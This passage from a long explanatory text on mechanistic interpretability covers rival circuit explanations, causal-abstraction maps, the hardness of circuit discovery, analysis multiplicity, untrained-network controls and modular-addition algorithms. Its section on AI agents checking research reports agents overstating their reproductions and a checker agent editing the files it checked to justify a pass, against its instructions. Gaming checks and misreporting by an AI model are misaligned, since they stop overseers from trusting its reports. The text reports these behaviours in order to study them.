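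Now define r = h₁ − h₃ and s = h₂ − h₃. Then r is 1 only when "a AND NOT b" is true, and s is 1 only when "b AND NOT a" is true. The output is r + s, because (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃) = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. Swapping r or s between inputs therefore always produces the answer the two-case formula predicts, so the IIA is again 100%.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested both search strategies on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In one network trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits that made no errors. They interpreted each circuit by assigning logical operations to its units. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are ways of placing an algorithm in the network that pass every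 swap and include no unnecessary units.

Totals like these depend on which explanations one counts as the same. If a researcher decides that a low activation means "true" at some unit, an OR becomes a NOR and the formula changes, but few people would call the result a new mechanism. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss as relabelings because they consist of different parts of the network.

The counts rose with network size, one median from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. They fell when a single network learned several tasks, perhaps because each task limits how the others can use the shared units. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits, a task without a simple logical formula.

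### When the mapping does the work

The variables r and s were simple combinations of units, but causal abstraction permits much more complicated ones. A researcher may use any reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to translate a layer's activations into new variables, swap some of those variables and translate the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if nothing restricts this function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions:

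1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as all texts do.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof works because, by the second assumption, a layer's activations uniquely identify the input. An unrestricted map can use them to look up the input and assign the values the algorithm's variables should have. A swap then creates a combination of variables that no ordinary input produces, so the map can translate it into any activation. By the third assumption, some activation leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the map can be chosen to produce that one. The proof holds even if the network never computes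 the algorithm's variables, because the map computes them.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

They tested whether training can find such maps by trying maps of increasing complexity on Pythia, a family of language models. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had one inner variable, recording whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the most flexible maps, the IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, because these models violate its fifth assumption.

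A perfect score from a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a network runs the algorithm. Testing the map on new data helps only if the data differ from the training data in a relevant way. The maps worked on unseen prompts with familiar names but failed when the names were also unfamiliar. Training may also fail to find a perfect map even when one exists. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms stayed near 50%, about the level of guessing, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

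### Why nobody can check every candidate

XOR has only four inputs, but GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10^94, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A machine testing 10^18 prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^36. There are also too many candidate circuits to test, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10^43 subsets. To measure every subset, He and colleagues first narrowed the heads down to the 14 most influential, which left 16,384 subsets, and tested these on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

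Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that, for networks of ordinary units, finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the output is *NP-hard*, whether the circuit has to work on one input or on all of them. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no search method, even one that avoids trying every candidate, can find the smallest circuit in every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size (for example, as its square or cube).

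In one proof, Adolfi and colleagues translate a known hard problem into a network. Given a set of people and a record of who knows whom, the problem is to find k people who all know one another. The network has one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two extra units. Its weights are chosen so that such a group exists exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 units. For a group of three, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units. Any fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find these groups quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

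In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the same three researchers classified many more questions. The table gives some of their results.

| Question | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most u units reproduce the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
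| Can patching at most k units from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k units include a part of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one unit it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, in this case because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every input. The class #P covers counting problems, so there is probably no fast general way to count a network's rival circuits. Limiting a network to a few layers does not make the hard problems in the table easy. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help in general either, because no fast method can guarantee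 one within a fixed number of units of the smallest.

These results concern the worst case, and the proofs use networks that encode puzzles, which training might never produce. Real networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Programs called SAT solvers already handle many large NP-complete problems well, and Adolfi and colleagues note that some circuit questions could be translated for these programs to solve. But they think the evidence so far, including the inconsistent results of existing search methods, counts against real networks having a structure that makes circuits especially easy to find.

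Hardness also doesn't prevent anyone from testing a particular circuit on a particular set of inputs, which takes about one run per input. Some questions are also easier, such as the one in the last row of the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, a widely used program that deletes connections one at a time, is good at answering that question. The circuit it finds may work and include something essential, but also contain many parts it doesn't need.

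### Is it enough to predict and control?

Adolfi and colleagues take a pragmatic view of circuits, in which a good circuit lets people describe a behaviour briefly and predict or control it precisely. If two explanations both do this, it may not matter that they differ.

For the three-unit XOR network, this reply is right. The exclusion and two-case readings use different variables, but each set can be converted into the other, and both readings give the same equation for the output. They predict the same result for any change to the three units, so it makes no practical difference which formula the network "really" uses.

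The reply is less convincing for explanations that leave parts of the network out. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, each is a circuit with no error, but a researcher who knows about only one would wrongly expect removing it to stop the behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports hints of similar redundancy in three small language models. Patching 12 selected neurons changed the preferred answer to 28 two-step questions, for instance from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer, so someone who wanted to prevent the change would need to know about both.

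Explanations can also agree on every tested input and disagree on others. A pragmatic standard would reject Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which failed to predict what happens with new names. But with 10^94 possible prompts, researchers can apply the standard only to a sample. In alignment work, the important prompts may be ones nobody has thought of, such as those that would lead a usually harmless model to do something dangerous. Two explanations that fit the sample equally well could give opposite predictions about those prompts, and a researcher would have no grounds for acting on one rather than the other until someone found a test that distinguishes them.

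### Do stricter criteria leave one explanation?

If too many explanations pass a test, researchers can make it stricter, most obviously by preferring smaller circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that "minimal" can mean at least four things. Its example is a network that combines the outputs of six components by XOR. Component 1 outputs b, components 2 and 3 output a, components 4 and 5 output a XOR b, and component 6 always outputs 0. Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the network outputs b.

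- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one component it cannot lose. Components 1 to 5 qualify.
- A *locally minimal* circuit fails if it loses any single component. Components 1, 2 and 3 qualify, although removing 2 and 3 together does no harm.
- A *subset-minimal* circuit fails whichever component or group of components it loses. Components 2 and 4 qualify, since a XOR (a XOR b) = b.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest of all, which here is component 1 alone.

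The strictest definition leaves a single circuit in this example, but that circuit describes the network poorly. It omits component 4, yet removing component 4 would change the network's answer from b to a. The smallest circuit contains only enough to produce the behaviour, and the network may do much more. The strictest definition can also produce ties. If the network had two extra components that both output b, they would cancel each other and leave the answer unchanged, but there would then be three equally small circuits.

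Combining criteria does not guarantee a unique result either. The researchers who first described GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification required it to be faithful, complete (including everything the model uses for the task) and minimal. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can meet the formal versions of all three requirements and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them.

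Researchers can also raise the standard by requiring a circuit to agree with the network on more inputs. Hadad and colleagues use software that can prove statements about a network for a continuous range of inputs, such as every slight alteration of an image. In the vision networks they tested, circuits selected by ordinary sampling stopped agreeing with the network after even tiny alterations. Their own circuits were proven to agree over the whole range. Such proofs rule out many bad explanations, as do proofs of a network's overall accuracy, but they don't limit how many circuits could pass. The networks were also standard benchmarks for this kind of software, which are far smaller than a modern language model.

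Researchers usually restrict alignment maps to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support for this. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, their most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The linear map improved roughly as the model learned the task, as expected if it measured something the model was learning. But its score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards trusting linear maps here, but say they cannot give a formal reason. There is also good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

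Requiring explanations to be linear would not leave only one, because both readings of the three-unit XOR network are linear. A stricter rule that allowed only perpendicular directions would exclude the variables r and s, even though no experiment on the network counts against them. Researchers can likewise divide one language model's activations into rival sets of features.

### Are tiny networks a special case?

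The most thorough evidence that several explanations can fit the same network comes from networks with no practical use. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks with several tasks. Language models are far larger and do far more, so one cannot simply extrapolate from these results to them.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect large models to have many circuits for the same task. Each connection contributes to the final score, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of distinguishable totals. Forty connections, for example, have about 10^12 subsets. If their totals all lie between −10 and 10, and a difference of 0.01 never changes the answer, only about 2,000 totals differ enough to matter, so huge numbers of subsets must give practically the same result. The paper proves that a task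 can have several circuits that share few connections and are all faithful to the model's behaviour.

Circuits also vary in real language models, but experiments suggest that the variation often doesn't reflect different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, much as in Huang's copying test. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones, but the connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million weights, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed when Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction with tokens of the same frequency.

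Their method can detect separate mechanisms. In six small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, it correctly found that the rules relied on different components. The 75 circuits for the copying task are therefore probably alternative partial descriptions of one computation in each model. However, they did not look for differences inside individual components, and their test could have missed very small differences in performance.

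This is more encouraging than the 85 circuits of the XOR network might suggest, but a list of components is still a poor basis for claims about mechanism. Finding little overlap between two such lists does not establish whether the computations differ.

Another approach, from He and colleagues, is to make claims that do not require a unique explanation. They define an information distance D*, which measures how much each trial helps, on average, to distinguish the network from the most similar network that would violate the claim. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim reliably. If it is positive, an experiment can establish the claim with an error rate of at most α, but needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For a distance of 0.01 and an error rate of 5%, that minimum is about 300 trials.

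He and colleagues recorded 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, before running the interventions, and their tests confirmed 220. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer, meaning that patching those heads transfers the answer from one prompt to another often enough to exceed a chosen threshold. The claim is true whether one set of heads does this or twenty do. Some narrow questions had a unique answer. In each of five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, exactly one pair among the 144 heads was enough to carry the answer in indirect object identification.

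## How analysis choices change the result, and how to design against it

When several circuits can account for the same behaviour, the one a researcher reports depends partly on how they searched for it. Search programs have many settings, and published studies use different ones, so two careful researchers could ask the same question about the same network and publish contradictory answers. Recent studies have measured how often this happens, and researchers have borrowed several safeguards from other sciences.

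### From prompts to a circuit

A researcher looking for the circuit behind indirect object identification has at least five choices to make:

1. *Prompts.* The researcher writes or generates a set of sentences like the one about Mary and John.
2. *Corruption.* The researcher decides what to patch in place of a connection's normal signal, for example its value on a prompt with different names or its average.
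3. *Scoring method.* Each connection gets a score for its effect on the output, which the researcher can measure exactly or estimate.
4. *Metric.* The effect on the output can mean a change in the logit difference between the two names, or a change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
5. *Threshold.* Only connections that matter enough stay in the circuit, and the researcher decides how much is enough.

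The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one circuit has 10 connections, another has 28, and they share 3, the index is 3/(10 + 28 − 3) = 3/35, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for identical circuits.

Circuits with little overlap may still lead to the same conclusion, so it helps to compare the conclusions as well. The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, support different claims. If N analyses produce several claims, and n_c of them support claim c, the flip rate is

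F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose that six of ten analyses place a behaviour in a network's early layers, three place it in the late layers and one places it in the middle. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different analyses. The two claims agree in 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of these pairs, so the flip rate, the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. Two researchers who each ran a different analysis, chosen at random from the ten, would disagree more often than they agreed, even though a majority of the analyses support one claim.

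### Real variation and approximation error

Computing exact scores takes two forward passes for every connection on every prompt. Pythia-160M has 11,467 connections by Makou and colleagues' count, so scoring them all on 100 prompts would take about 2.3 million passes. Most researchers instead approximate the scores with a method such as *edge attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient.

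The shortcut can be badly wrong when the change is large. The earlier unit, with inputs 3 and 4 and multipliers 2 and −1, has an output of 2, which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the first input is 2. If a patch changes that input from 3 to 0, the shortcut predicts a change of 2 × (−3) = −6, but the output can only fall from 2 to 0. A refinement called *integrated gradients* averages the gradient over the path from 3 to 0. The gradient is 2 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 2/3 × (−3) = −2, which is correct.

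In their 2026 study, Méloux and colleagues compared this shortcut with their exact scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact scores across prompts was often about half the mean, and that variation comes from the network itself. With the shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The additional variation came from the approximation, and a better method could remove it. The researchers could run the exact calculation only for this model and two tasks, so nobody knows how much of the variation in larger models comes from the network and how much from the approximation.

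They then measured how much the finished circuits varied in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, and completing a date with a later year than one already mentioned. For each task, they made 100 new sets of prompts by *bootstrap resampling* (drawing at random from the original set, with repeats allowed) and reran the whole search on each set.

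The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The index was higher for circuits from freshly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799), though the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks. The Llama models' circuits were less stable than GPT-2's. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

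Changing the settings could matter even more than changing the prompts. On the date task, two of seven configurations produced the circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the example above. Both gave a different answer from the full Llama model on about a fifth of the prompts, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. On indirect object identification, the seven circuits had 3 to 12 connections, and each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them reproduced the behaviour, their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits in general.

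### Faithfulness depends on how one tests it

The faithfulness scores that a researcher might use to choose between rival circuits depend on the test. Suppose a search program keeps only one of head A's outgoing connections, the one to head B. A strict test removes A's other outgoing connections. A looser test, which Makou and colleagues describe as more common, keeps them all because A is part of the circuit. In their experiments with copied sequences, the looser test raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high published score may therefore belong to a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

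The search method also affects how well a circuit of a given size works. In Pythia models with more than 160 million weights, the circuits that ACDC found recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a method based on integrated gradients recovered only 2% to 15%. Makou and colleagues attribute such failures to scoring each connection separately, which can select connections that do not join up.

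In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They examined one part of the pipeline, and a later study used the software they released to vary nearly all of it.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits could supply this documentation. For that to work, two competent analysts would have to reach compatible conclusions. Mahale tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

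Mahale combined options for seven analysis choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the metric, all taken from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components took part. One search method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold.

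Pairs of analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion, which 41.1% of the analyses supported, was that many components, mainly in early layers, produce the behaviour. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that a few components, mainly in late layers, produce it. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, though random circuits of a typical size would share about 0.3%.

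No single choice was responsible for the flips. Having every analyst use the same metric would have lowered the flip rate the most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the seed, which in this study determined which prompts the program sampled, lowered the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Circuit size made a bigger difference. Mahale's strictest analysis removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%). In a similar comparison that left size in the statements, discovered circuits of equal size disagreed 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%, so the discovered circuits carry some information. Without the control for size, random circuits had looked more consistent than the discovered ones. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model,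 so the program always produces the same statement about it.

The figure for equal sizes averages over very different circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and Mahale's counts imply that these accounted for roughly 87% of the disagreements. The smallest circuits gave the right answer on only about half the prompts, no better than guessing between the two names. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, but so did random circuits of those sizes. Neither the smallest nor the largest circuits are much use for judging whether good circuits agree. Among circuits of 20 to 2,000 connections, about 46% of pairs of equal size disagreed. Accuracy rose with size, so some of these circuits probably also did the task badly. An analyst could avoid part of the problem by interpreting only circuits that can do the task, but nobody has shown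 how much disagreement would remain.

Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can be partial descriptions of one computation. Mahale argues that this doesn't explain the disagreement here, because whether one circuit answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether another did. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two circuits that each leave out a different part of the same mechanism would also make unrelated mistakes. Makou and colleagues used a more direct test, adding connections found under one condition to circuits for another, but they studied a different task and used a single search method.

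Mahale's results cover one model and one task. Mahale published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M that states what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not carried it out by August 2026.

### Plans made in advance and predictions on new inputs

With so many defensible settings, a researcher can try several and report the one with the clearest result, perhaps without noticing that this is a form of selection. Researchers can guard against this through *preregistration*, which means publishing their hypotheses, settings and standards of success before running the experiment. Mahale set a flip rate of 20% as the threshold for instability and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome so that neither could appear as a surprise.

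A plan made in advance can still specify the wrong quantity. Mahale predicted that the statements would disagree at least 10 percentage points more often than the circuits' answers did. The difference was 33 points, so the prediction succeeded. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the difference was less than 10 points at six of ten sizes. Because the plan was public, readers can see that the successful test was planned and that the more informative comparison came later.

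Testing on new inputs catches a different error. A search program that ranks thousands of connections on a few hundred prompts will pick some that matter only on those prompts. Huang guarded against this by splitting the copying prompts into two halves. Makou and colleagues set each model's threshold on a mixed set of tokens and used it for both rare and common tokens, so they could not adjust it to make the groups look different.

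New inputs are most informative when they differ from the original ones in a way that could expose a mistake, as the unfamiliar names did in the test of Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data with standard methods. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without allowing for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

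*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. The experimenters gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights and trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using its activations. The probes did better than chance even though the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help, because the activations do contain the information. The words "wonderful" and "terrible" enter the network as different lists of numbers, and random layers usually keep them different. A probe therefore has to do better on the trained network than on an untrained one before its success can be credited to training.

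The proposed test runs the same analysis on B untrained copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 untrained copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, it is about 0.048. The copies need no training, so the control takes little compute.

None of the trained BERT model's layers was significantly better than those of 100 untrained copies for telling positive reviews from negative ones, although every trained layer did better than guessing and the later layers showed an upward trend. Only the middle layers were significantly better for identifying parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it comes from the words themselves.

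The third test was whether a probe could recover the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The control kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the randomised layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the control. The trained later layers therefore contribute to the result, but far less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

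A control with every weight randomised would instead have tested whether training had any effect at all. Other options include randomising one block, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint from early in training. Researchers need to say which control they used and why. A result that passes any of these controls shows only that the information depends on training. To show that the network uses the information, researchers still need an intervention.

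The comparison with an untrained network also depends on analysis choices. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at pictures. An untrained network matched the activity of V1, an early visual area, better than a trained network did when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not when they were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. A follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), traced the untrained network's lead to a convention for normalising the data. Under that convention, the comparison had mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the network overall, especially for the untrained network. With a method specified in advance, the trained network matched V1 better in both of the datasets examined. The first study's advice to always include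 an untrained control still holds, but a surprising result from the control needs as much checking as any other.

### Known mechanisms and tests of a single circuit

Researchers can run a method on an untrained network to check whether the method reports mechanisms that aren't there. To check whether it identifies real mechanisms correctly, they need a network whose workings they already know.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A method that checks only whether a circuit reproduces the output will accept A alone, B alone, or both. The builder knows that both units are connected to the output, so a method that reports only B has failed. Researchers can improve the method by also checking whether the circuit predicts what happens when they change a unit's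 value. If X is 0 and they set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such intervention.

For something closer to a real model, researchers can train a network on a task with known rules, but the network may not follow the rules in the way they expect. Makou and colleagues checked for this in the six small transformers they used to test their method. One cue told the model to copy a token from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. Without this step, a failure to find two circuits could have meant either that the method was bad or that the network had only one.

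Researchers can test a particular circuit statistically even when they don't know the true mechanism, using tests that Claudia Shi and colleagues developed in 2024. One approach is to compare the circuit with many random circuits of the same size, using the formula for p given above. If a tenth of the random circuits reproduce the model's answers equally well, there is little reason to think the search found anything. Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Tests like these catch circuits that don't do what their discoverers claim. However, as Méloux and colleagues point out, they take the circuit as given, so a circuit could pass even if a new sample of prompts would have produced a different one.

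Independent reanalysis can catch errors that none of these controls was designed to catch. In brain imaging, research groups have analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and reached different results. Reanalysis is easier for neural networks, since anyone can download the same weights, but it takes time that few researchers have. It is therefore an obvious job for AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and decide what to do next.

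### Can AI agents check the work?

A basic test is whether an agent can reproduce a published result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one numerical result in advance and decided how close the agent had to come. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the code, data and trained weights were all available, and 27% when it had to train the network itself. When there was no code, the best agent reproduced 15%. Overall, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

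In 76 attempts the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the accepted range. Variation between training runs may explain some of these misses. In another 63 the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents stopped long before they ran out. The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. One agent reported 43 reproductions, but the study's auditor, a language model, confirmed only 10 of its runs.

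The papers came from across machine learning, and the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest agents could reproduce research on the inner workings of neural networks.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of research more directly. It gave an agent system claims from 16 recent papers without the papers or their code, so the system had to design its own experiments. Human experts scored the system's use of data at 87.2%, its experimental design at 83.3%, its execution at 92.2% and its analysis at 86.5%. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower. The scores measure how carefully the systems worked, for instance whether they kept training and test data apart and used real interventions to test causal claims. They don't measure how many of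 the 16 claims held up.

Agreement with a published paper can also mislead, because an agent that already knows the answer does not provide an independent check. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits from six published analyses. Its explanations often matched the human ones. But when they asked the model about the circuit for indirect object identification without letting it run any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles from memory.

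To see how much the agent relied on memory, researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its performance dropped sharply once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling, its performance barely changed, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still make out the pattern.

Some disagreements revealed problems in the published analyses. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published description would have penalized it for a reasonable doubt.

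Agents may be more useful for checking whether a study's code and data support its conclusions. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 they missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the agent could read only the final report, or could see the code but not run it.

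More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Some checks covered minor faults such as redundant code, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs of the checker, so this figure doesn't measure how many findings were wrong. Other faults were serious. One AI-written report said that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong answer. Another gave a key correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it was calculated on only the first 20 examples. On the full set, the correlation was 0.72. A project by human researchers lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

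The human review was small, with three of the paper's own authors serving as reviewers and only one of them examining each project. They still found 20 problems that the agent had missed. In one case, a report presented a score from one part of a task as an average over the whole task. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files and monitor them for changes.

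## Disputes over small networks that do arithmetic

Researchers can test a large language model on only a tiny share of its possible prompts, but they can test a network trained on a small arithmetic task on every possible input. A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, which take moments to run, and researchers can also inspect every weight. Even so, they have published conflicting explanations of such networks, first for modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a dial, and then for combining permutations.

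### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero when the total reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs as training data. The networks soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. They learned to add unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as *grokking*.

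Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds by turning a dial. With 12 numbers, the method works like this:

1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Here w is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. It finds the point at the sum of the two angles, using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
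3. It compares this point with every possible answer c and gives c the logit

Q_Clock = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The answer 1 gets cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, directly opposite 1 on the dial, gets −1. This procedure is now called the Clock algorithm. Its second step requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

With 113 numbers on the dial, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so the network uses several dials at once. On a dial of frequency k, each number is k steps round the circle from the one before, so w = 2πk/113. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

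The evidence for this account looked strong. The formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with the fitted formula cut its loss on new pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

### The Pizza algorithm

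Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply information from the two inputs. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the two inputs before passing them to its MLP. This second network had no easy way to carry out the Clock's second step, but it still learned the task.

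Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on the line through the centre that joins the hour hand's positions at half past twelve and half past six. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line nearest to the midpoint. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called Pizza.

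The midpoint is close to the rim if the two numbers are close together and close to the centre if they are far apart. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and this factor also appears in the logit:

Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums (8, 10 and 12), but they all have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. In the formula, a difference of six hours is 180°, and the cosine of half that angle is cos 90° = 0, so every answer gets a logit of zero.

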